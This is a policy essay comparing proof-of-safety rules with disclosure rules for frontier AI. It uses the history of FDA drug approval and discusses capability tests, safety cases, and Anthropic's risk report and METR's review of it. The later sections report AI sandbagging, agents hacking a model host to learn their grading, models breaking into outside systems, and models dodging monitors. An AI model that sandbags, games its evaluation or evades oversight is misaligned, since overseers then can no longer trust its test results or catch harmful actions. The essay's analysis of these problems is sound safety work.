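# Proof of safety before release versus mandatory disclosure in frontier AI regulation

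## What the two kinds of rule ask of a developer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure but only a rough indicator of danger. Most proposals to regulate them are motivated by catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage. For example, a model could help a small group through the hard steps of making a working biological weapon, or a cyberattack could shut down a power grid.

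Legislators can require the developer to show, before anybody uses the model, that this risk is acceptable. Or they can let the developer decide whether to release the model, but require the developer to publish how it manages the risk and to report what goes wrong.

Under a proof-of-safety rule, a developer must present evidence that a model is safe, called an affirmative safety demonstration, before releasing it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for AI in which a regulator lists kinds of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and the developer must produce evidence that it stays below that level. The paper's example level for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The approach comes from older industries. The designer of a US nuclear reactor, for instance, must show that serious damage to the core is expected less than once in 10,000 years.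 The burden of proof lies with the developer throughout. By "proof", supporters mean evidence good enough to place the risk below a stated level. Nobody can prove mathematically that a frontier model is safe, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban.

A disclosure regime requires developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but not to get approval before release. The plan is usually a frontier AI framework, a document in which a company describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Companies were writing these frameworks before any law required it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, covers twelve of them. Eight include a commitment to hold back a model if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. A disclosure law can make such commitments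 legally binding. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

### One model under both rules

Suppose a developer has just finished a model that scores well above specialists on written virology questions. Biologists who spend two weeks with it are unsure whether it could get a patient novice through the steps of making a known pathogen, because its protocols are good but contain mistakes that only an expert would catch. Nobody has observed novices using it in a laboratory, which would take months. The developer concludes that it cannot rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

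If a developer's tests cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, a rule that requires an affirmative safety demonstration bars its release, because inconclusive results are not evidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 or any other threshold. The developer has to run better tests, add protections and show that they work, or give up the release. Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes the inconclusive results, describes its precautions, and may release the model immediately. To stop the release, a government would need some further power and would probably have to argue from the same tests that the model is dangerous.

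A developer can release a plainly harmless model under either rule, and many developers have promised to hold back a plainly dangerous one. The choice of rule matters much more when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models, because the burden of proof then determines whether the model is released.

### Five questions for any rule

Real laws are messier than this pair, and the labels that politicians put on them are a poor guide. Five questions bring out the differences:

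1. **Who bears the burden of proof?** When nobody can settle whether a model is dangerous, either the developer has to wait or the government has to let the release go ahead.
2. **What standard must the developer meet?** It may be a number, a list of abilities that the model must not have, or a phrase such as "reasonable care".
3. **What evidence counts?** A law may accept the developer's own tests, or insist on outside ones, or say nothing about the matter.
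4. **Who decides, and when?** The decision may fall to the company, an auditor, an agency or a court, and it may come before training, before release or only after an accident.
5. **What happens on failure?** A developer that falls short may lose the right to release, pay a fine, or merely have to publish a correction.

The standard is the hardest of these to write down. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected figures from other fields. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still far too unreliable to determine a decision in this way. They therefore recommend settling how much risk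 is acceptable, working out which abilities would push a model past that level, and then deciding mainly on whether the model has those abilities. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the level of risk. METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level is acceptable, so regulators could not have borrowed one from the industry at that time. Wasil and colleagues offer 1 in 100,000 only as an illustration, and their table omits the time period that a real rule would need.

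### What lies between

The two kinds of rule are the ends of a range. Between them, a legislature might add liability for unreasonable risk to a pure disclosure regime. Developers would still release on their own judgement, but a court could later find that they had not taken reasonable care, meaning the precautions a prudent party would take in the circumstances, and order them to pay. A developer would then have a reason to worry about its inconclusive biology tests even though nobody is entitled to see them before release.

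Mandatory audits add an outside reviewer, and their effect depends on the auditor's task. Checking that a company followed its own plan is a modest job, while judging whether the plan is any good is close to what an approving agency does. In either case, an unfavorable audit blocks a release only if the law provides for it.

A government may also hold a power to halt releases, which lets developers release models unless an official steps in. The effect on developers depends almost entirely on what the official must show. If reasonable doubt is enough, developers face something close to premarket approval, a rule that forbids the sale of a product until a regulator has approved it. If the official must show that a catastrophe is likely, the doubtful model in the example stays on the market. A government with a strong power to halt releases may therefore constrain developers more than one with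 a lenient approval process.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

All of these arrangements need evidence about what a model can do. Wasil and colleagues list three technical kinds: how the model behaves, what goes on inside it, and how the developer trained it. They also include evidence about the company itself, such as its information security and its ability to respond to emergencies. They conceded in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Safety arguments have therefore relied largely on evidence about behaviour, above all from dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

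Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes such testing in biology. In two long tasks, the model must plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus from start to finish. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, many of which textbooks don't answer, with images to interpret. In another test, the model must design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a virus and still get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Besides these automatic tests, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

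### The inability argument

As long as models did badly on such tests, developers had a simple case for release, the inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as an argument that a model could not perform some dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. The evidence may be direct, where the model tries the dangerous task or something like it and fails, or indirect, where the model lacks a skill that the task requires.

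The reasoning is that a model that could really help to make a weapon would do well on the test, because the test is easier than the real task. This model did badly, so it could not really help.

A regulator has good reason to like this argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as its example the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that claim is true, it hardly matters whether someone steals the model or tricks it into answering harmful requests.

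Tests can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model does its best and the testers give it suitable tools and enough attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, that one set of tests was narrow, and that others were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they also argue that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that, when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag on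 tests without being caught.

High scores weaken the argument more than any of this, because they remove its second step. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts average 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

These results do not prove that the model is dangerous, because a model could pass the test without being a capable weapons assistant. On the DNA task, the model met every criterion for only one virus in ten, and Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would. Specialists who worked with the model found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and guessed some doses. Of three chemists, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable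 expert's and one gave it a score of 0.

So the developer can't tell from the tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that the model "may cross" its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It treats the model as if it had crossed. It still calls the risk low, but that claim now has to rest on the safeguards that keep a capable model from causing harm, not on test scores. These safeguards are refusal training, monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's files.

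### When developers stopped ruling things out

Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model had been clearly below that threshold. Opus 4 did better on the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed the stronger protections but "could not rule out the need", so it applied them as a precaution. They included programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways to bypass those programs, and tighter security against theft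 of the model.

This approach fell between the two pure rules. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for caution, as a regulator requiring proof of safety would, but it responded by adding safeguards and went ahead with the release. No outsider had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI was close behind in biology. That June, its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk level (Fortune, 2025). The same thing happened later in cybersecurity, and faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security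 rules. On 3 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it with stronger safeguards.

The leading models at the end of 2026 are in the same position. Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards people could misuse the model "to cause serious damage". Anthropic explained in August that if the safeguards detect a request for dangerous biology, a less capable model answers instead.

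Anthropic still makes the inability argument for its second, higher biological threshold, which covers models that could stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 it called its conclusion that its models fall short of this threshold a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the November model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have counted as crossing it. The objection is fair, because an outsider cannot check a claim of inability without knowing what result would contradict it.

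An argument from safeguards needs more parts than an argument from inability. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the developer admits that the system could cause serious harm, and must then show that restrictions prevent that harm, that nobody will modify the system to get round them, and that nobody will steal it. Some of these are claims about people, and they can stop being true after release if someone finds a new way to defeat the safeguards. However, relying on safeguards also has an advantage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so that it relies mainly on safeguards. Many flaws that would defeat an inability argument on its own matter less in the reworked case, and the paper argues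 that there is a strong case for dropping the inability part.

Anthropic describes the residual risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after safeguards, as "low, but still not negligible". A disclosure rule requires the company to publish an assessment like this. Under a rule that requires the company to demonstrate safety, a regulator would have to decide whether the residual risk is low enough.

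## Drug approval: the model for proof before sale

Medicines are the best-known case of proof before sale. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and that it works. People who want similar rules for AI often call for "an FDA for AI". Congress created the drug approval requirement in two main steps, 24 years apart, each after a disaster.

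### How the burden moved

In 1937 more than a hundred people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The political scientist David Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the act left the agency weak. A company could sell its drug unless the FDA rejected the application within sixty days, which it could do only on limited grounds. The agency could not demand evidence that a drug worked. Nobody supervised tests on people, and much of the evidence that companies submitted amounted to testimonials. According to the FDA's history, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962.

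Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, because the company had not tested it adequately. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation", so doctors still gave it to about 20,000 Americans and did not have to tell them it was experimental. Ten American women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with birth defects.

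Critics doubt that the FDA's rules deserve credit for keeping thalidomide off the market. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the agency was still reviewing the application when the harm came to light, and sees no reason to think it would eventually have rejected the drug. Cato also quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter rules of 1962 would have let it through. Nobody can test that claim, but the point about timing is sound. The delay protected Americans because people in other countries took the drug in the meantime and evidence of harm emerged.

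The 1962 amendments kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it, whereas under the old law it went on sale if officials had not decided by the deadline. Companies also had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The new standard also applied to old drugs. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate some 4,000 drugs that the agency had cleared on safety alone, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *How FDA Grew*.

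Seidman illustrates what this meant for one manufacturer, Parke-Davis. Its application for one drug in 1938 ran to 27 pages, and its application for another in 1958 ran to 430. Its 1968 application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

### From animal tests to the market

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, describes the modern drug approval process. A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing it on people. The plan states which outcomes will count as success or failure (the endpoints), and the company and the FDA agree on these before the trial begins.

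Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, fewer than 100 people take the drug over several months, mainly so researchers can find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 may involve up to 3,000 people and last from one to four years. Most drugs fail during this process. By the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials became products.

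FDA staff then review the data and weigh the benefits against the harms. They can also inspect the company's records. No useful drug is harmless, so "safe" means the risk is acceptable given what the drug does for the patient. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and can issue a recall.

### What a trial can prove

Suppose that *n* patients take a drug in a trial and none of them suffers some serious event. The drug may still cause it occasionally. If the true rate is *p*, and patients react independently of one another, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

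(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

A trial of 3,000 patients in which the event never occurs therefore gives good evidence only that it strikes fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. A drug that seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of causing no such harm in a trial of that size, and would then injure about 100 of every million people who took it. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the level Wasil and colleagues use as an example for biological weapons, the company would need about 300,000 patients.

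The bound also applies only to people like those in the trial. Of the 20,000 Americans who received thalidomide, doctors reported 624 as pregnant. A trial of 3,000 people with the same mix would have included about 94 pregnant women, and finding no harm among them would have ruled out only risks above about 1 in 30 per pregnancy. The actual bound would have been weaker, because the drug does its damage in the first three months and many of the women would have been further along.

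It is also hard to tell whether a drug causes a common illness. Some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take, so researchers need a comparison group to see whether a drug causes more of them. The same comparison shows whether the drug works. These experiments are hard to do well. A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

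Some harms appear only after approval. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, found that 4.2% later left the market. It cites an earlier US figure of 2.9% (16 of 548 drugs). Serious warnings are more common than withdrawals. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested on rodents, cites research finding that about a third of the new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, usually a new warning of the most serious kind.

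A 1994 US law lets companies sell dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal products, without approval. Companies must notify the FDA in advance about some new ingredients, but the government has to prove that a product is unsafe before it can remove it. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004. The same doubts about a new drug would have been a reason to withhold approval.

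### What approval cost and what it bought

The number of new drugs fell steeply after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (compounds never marketed before) in the United States between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five after that.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the whole drop in new drugs. He built a model in which companies respond to demand for medicines, fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He treated the difference between this forecast and the actual number as the effect of regulation. By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. But he estimated that they lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another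 $50 million because competition was weaker, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman also suggested, more tentatively, that the country would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman answered that judgements of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant shift. But his method also attributes to regulation the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list several possible factors: researchers may have used up the easy discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and better toxicology had made testing more expensive.

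Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate these causes from the law. British companies worked with the same scientific knowledge and also remembered thalidomide. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation. On that basis, they estimated that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3 over the following decade, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

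This is better evidence than Peltzman's, although the British figures cover only two of the years before 1962, and the estimate assumes that the United States would otherwise have followed the British trend. The higher cost per drug also does not measure how valuable the missing drugs were, or how many people the new tests saved from bad ones.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States lagged well behind, and judged that Britain had gained more from early access than it lost through side effects. The FDA first denied the lag, but later retracted its denial and removed some bottlenecks. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. But practolol, one of the British heart drugs that critics cited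 as examples of the lag, turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Officials had reason to approve drugs slowly. An FDA commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but none that he could find on its failure to approve one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed one often don't know that it exists.

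Congress later pushed for faster reviews by setting deadlines. In 2008 Harvard researchers linked approvals made just before a deadline to later safety problems. One of these drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA disputed the data, but the researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Even if the link is real, it may partly reflect the kinds of drugs that take longest to review.

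Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit after sales begin. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 of these approvals outside cancer up to 2018. Patients got the drugs about four and a half years sooner. One in five of the follow-up trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the agency took more than eleven years to withdraw one approval for lack of evidence that the drug worked. No approval ended because of safety problems, though the FDA often added serious warnings.

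In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. He adds that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unregulated ones, so a strict rule may expose people to risks that the regulator never sees.

### Whether a frontier model is enough like a drug

Writers on AI policy draw different lessons from drug approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval rules for frontier AI, with several preparatory steps first. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve the most capable models before release. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI, the AI Now Institute describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful stage of regulation but doubts that it suits general-purpose models.

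AI Now's main objection to approving frontier models this way is that they have no defined use. The FDA's decision on a drug depends on the disease it is meant to treat. One of the agency's lawyers told Seidman, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." The FDA did approve thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnancies. Nobody can list everything people will do with a frontier model, so AI Now would rather apply this kind of review to finished products with a stated purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute would review high-risk products too, but it also wants the model itself to require approval, because a flaw in the model affects everything other companies build on it.

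The Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument on catastrophic risk. No company will apply for permission to sell a weapons assistant, so a regulator that reviewed only finished products would never examine that use. A regulator can also ask about a few named harms, such as biological weapons, without foreseeing every use of a model, though it would still miss any danger not on its list.

A drug is also a fixed object, as AI Now notes, while developers keep changing their models. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, but a phase 3 trial takes at least a year. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical software by letting a company file a plan for future changes and make them without new approval, as long as it stays within the plan. Such a plan is harder to apply to safeguards, since someone may find a way to defeat them even when the company has changed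 nothing.

Dangerous-capability tests resemble the early signs that accelerated approval accepts as endpoints, because a score on virology questions is a substitute for measuring whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Doctors can eventually check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Nobody can check a virology test against a record of real attacks with AI help, and nobody wants the attacks that would supply one. Agreeing on endpoints with a regulator in advance would still be an improvement, because it would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic does not make clear what result would count as crossing its higher biological threshold.

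The largest difference is in the population sampled. A drug trial samples from the patients who will take the drug, and they do not try to make it fail. A developer has no comparable sample of future attackers, who will choose their methods after studying the safeguards and may share whatever works. One successful attack can therefore lead to many, which violates the independence assumption behind the 3/*n* bound.

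Drugs and frontier models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with a serious disease may reasonably accept a dangerous drug because that patient also stands to benefit. A biological attack planned with a model's help could harm people who never used the model. AI Now wants regulators to demand evidence of benefits as well as risks, as the FDA does, but for a frontier model they would have to weigh benefits to some people against risks to others.

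Finally, the FDA's power depends on controlling sales, but a thief can steal an AI model before its release, and a developer can use it internally for months. The Ada Lovelace Institute would therefore also require developers to notify regulators before large training runs.

### Whether approval would produce new knowledge

AI Now's strongest argument for approval is that it produced knowledge about drugs, an argument that does not require models to closely resemble drugs. Before the FDA existed, AI Now says, the industry was opaque and people knew little about how medicines worked. Companies paid for the research because they could not sell without it, and a field of expertise grew up around the results. The FDA also analyzes the companies' data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions.

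A disclosure rule may reveal only what a company already knows. For the model with inconclusive virology results, the missing evidence was a study of novices working in a laboratory, which would take months. A developer that can release the model anyway has little commercial reason to run the study. If approval depended on the study, the developer would pay for it, and later regulators and developers could learn from its design. A legislature could instead order the study without making release depend on the outcome, but the company would then have less reason to do it well. AI Now considers fines a weak threat, since large technology companies can treat them as an ordinary expense.

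The argument depends on a regulator being able to describe a convincing study. Congress could demand "adequate and well-controlled" trials in 1962 because medical researchers already knew how to run them. There is no settled equivalent for testing a model's safeguards, and a regulator that required one too early might receive a lot of paperwork that didn't show whether the safeguards worked. It might also have to keep the most useful results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped novices with a pathogen could help an attacker.

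## A company's attempt to show low risk: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic already publishes periodic risk reports, which are written assessments of the catastrophic risk its models pose. These are close to what a proof-of-safety law would require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. In October METR reviewed the part about misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR agreed that the risk was low, but considered the report far from adequate for ruling misalignment out.

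### What a proof would have to contain

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, which spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, regulators mostly told engineers which design rules to follow, and critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole system was safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's worked example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The example allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with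 the model, and the developer has to write a new case once progress exceeds that allowance. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each of them.

To satisfy this, a developer has to show that it followed its own safety framework and also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below the company's capability thresholds is safe to release. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. An independent reviewer then examines the case before it goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board or a regulator.

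Wasil and colleagues describe what the evidence might look like. They give more weight to tests of behaviour when these are numerous, varied and representative of real use. For a model's internal workings, they suggest a test in which the developer gets a set of perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. Some have learned to obey only when they seem to be under observation, and the developer must identify these by examining the internals alone. For evidence about the company, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose visiting experts watch a nuclear plant operate, read its documents and interview its staff. Their example of a risk threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control over AI.

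Buhl and colleagues wanted governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support research on them, and consider using them later to check compliance with any future regulation. They did not ask governments to require safety cases straight away. Before decisions could rely heavily on safety cases, they wrote, the field needed better methods for writing them and enough capable reviewers. It also needed a way to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and nobody had one in 2024. They acknowledged critics who think safety cases give false comfort because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

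### What Anthropic claimed

The August report covers misalignment, chemical and biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could plausibly still support the old rating.

The rating applies to Mythos 5 and to a model the report calls Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall and used only inside Anthropic. Anthropic is concerned that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. A model can do this kind of harm without being publicly released. The report lists eight ways it could happen. The model could hold back effort on safety research or quietly sabotage it. It could plant flaws in code or training data that would help a future misaligned model. It could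 copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments.

Approval before release would come too late for a model in internal use. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for addressing misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release.

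Anthropic's argument divides misalignment into kinds and, for each, in effect multiplies three quantities:

risk = (chance that the problem exists) × (harm if nobody intervenes) × (chance that nobody stops it in time)

The product is small if any one of the three factors is small enough, so Anthropic can admit a weakness in one if it is strong in another. It gives its estimates in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm | Would Anthropic stop it? |
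|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, present only in particular situations | Harder to rule out | Low in expectation | Likely |

For the most dangerous case, in the middle row, Anthropic's argument depends mainly on the problem not existing. The company gives four reasons to believe that it doesn't. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic thinks it somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models went wrong without anybody noticing. And its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour, did not find severe misalignment.

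Anthropic became less sure of the second reason after an incident at OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

For the other two rows, much depends on detecting the model's harmful actions. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably need many attempts to do serious damage from inside the company, that monitors would cover many of these attempts and notice at least one, and that staff would then step in. Suppose a scheme takes ten actions and the monitors have a 30% chance of catching each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one action is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Mediocre monitoring is therefore enough against a clumsy model. But if the model can tell which actions the monitors cover, the chances are no longer independent,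 and all ten actions may go undetected.

### The claim that everything else depends on

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Most of the other claims depend on this one. If a model could hide what it was doing, it could pass the alignment assessment and avoid the monitors, and the clean record of earlier models would be less reassuring. This is another inability argument, in which the model supposedly cannot conceal its own misbehaviour.

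Decent evidence supports the claim. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that models in recent incidents left plenty of traces in their written reasoning and computer logs, and concludes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers.

People still have to find the traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The fourth break-in had gone unnoticed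 for seven months, even though the models had not tried very hard to hide.

That fourth case also weakens an earlier review. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found several parts of the argument weak. METR said its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR could not consider the January break-in, which happened in a test rather than in public use, because nobody knew about it at the time.

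The August report also discloses lapses at the company, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Some agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic's training also put pressure on the models' written reasoning. This matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it.

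### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes passages missing from the public one. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

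METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

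The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these findings, because an assessment is informative only to the extent that it would have come out differently if the risk were high. In a hypothetical case, a company's method gives a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high should lower that estimate only to about 7% after learning of a "low" rating. A 186-page report can have as little effect if its methods are not sensitive enough.

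METR's agreement also provides little evidence about later, more capable models if the risk was low mainly because the models of July 2026 were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic released a new version of Mythos in November. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic may therefore lose the inability argument for misalignment, as it lost the one for known biological weapons, and have to rely on safeguards that METR found less convincing.

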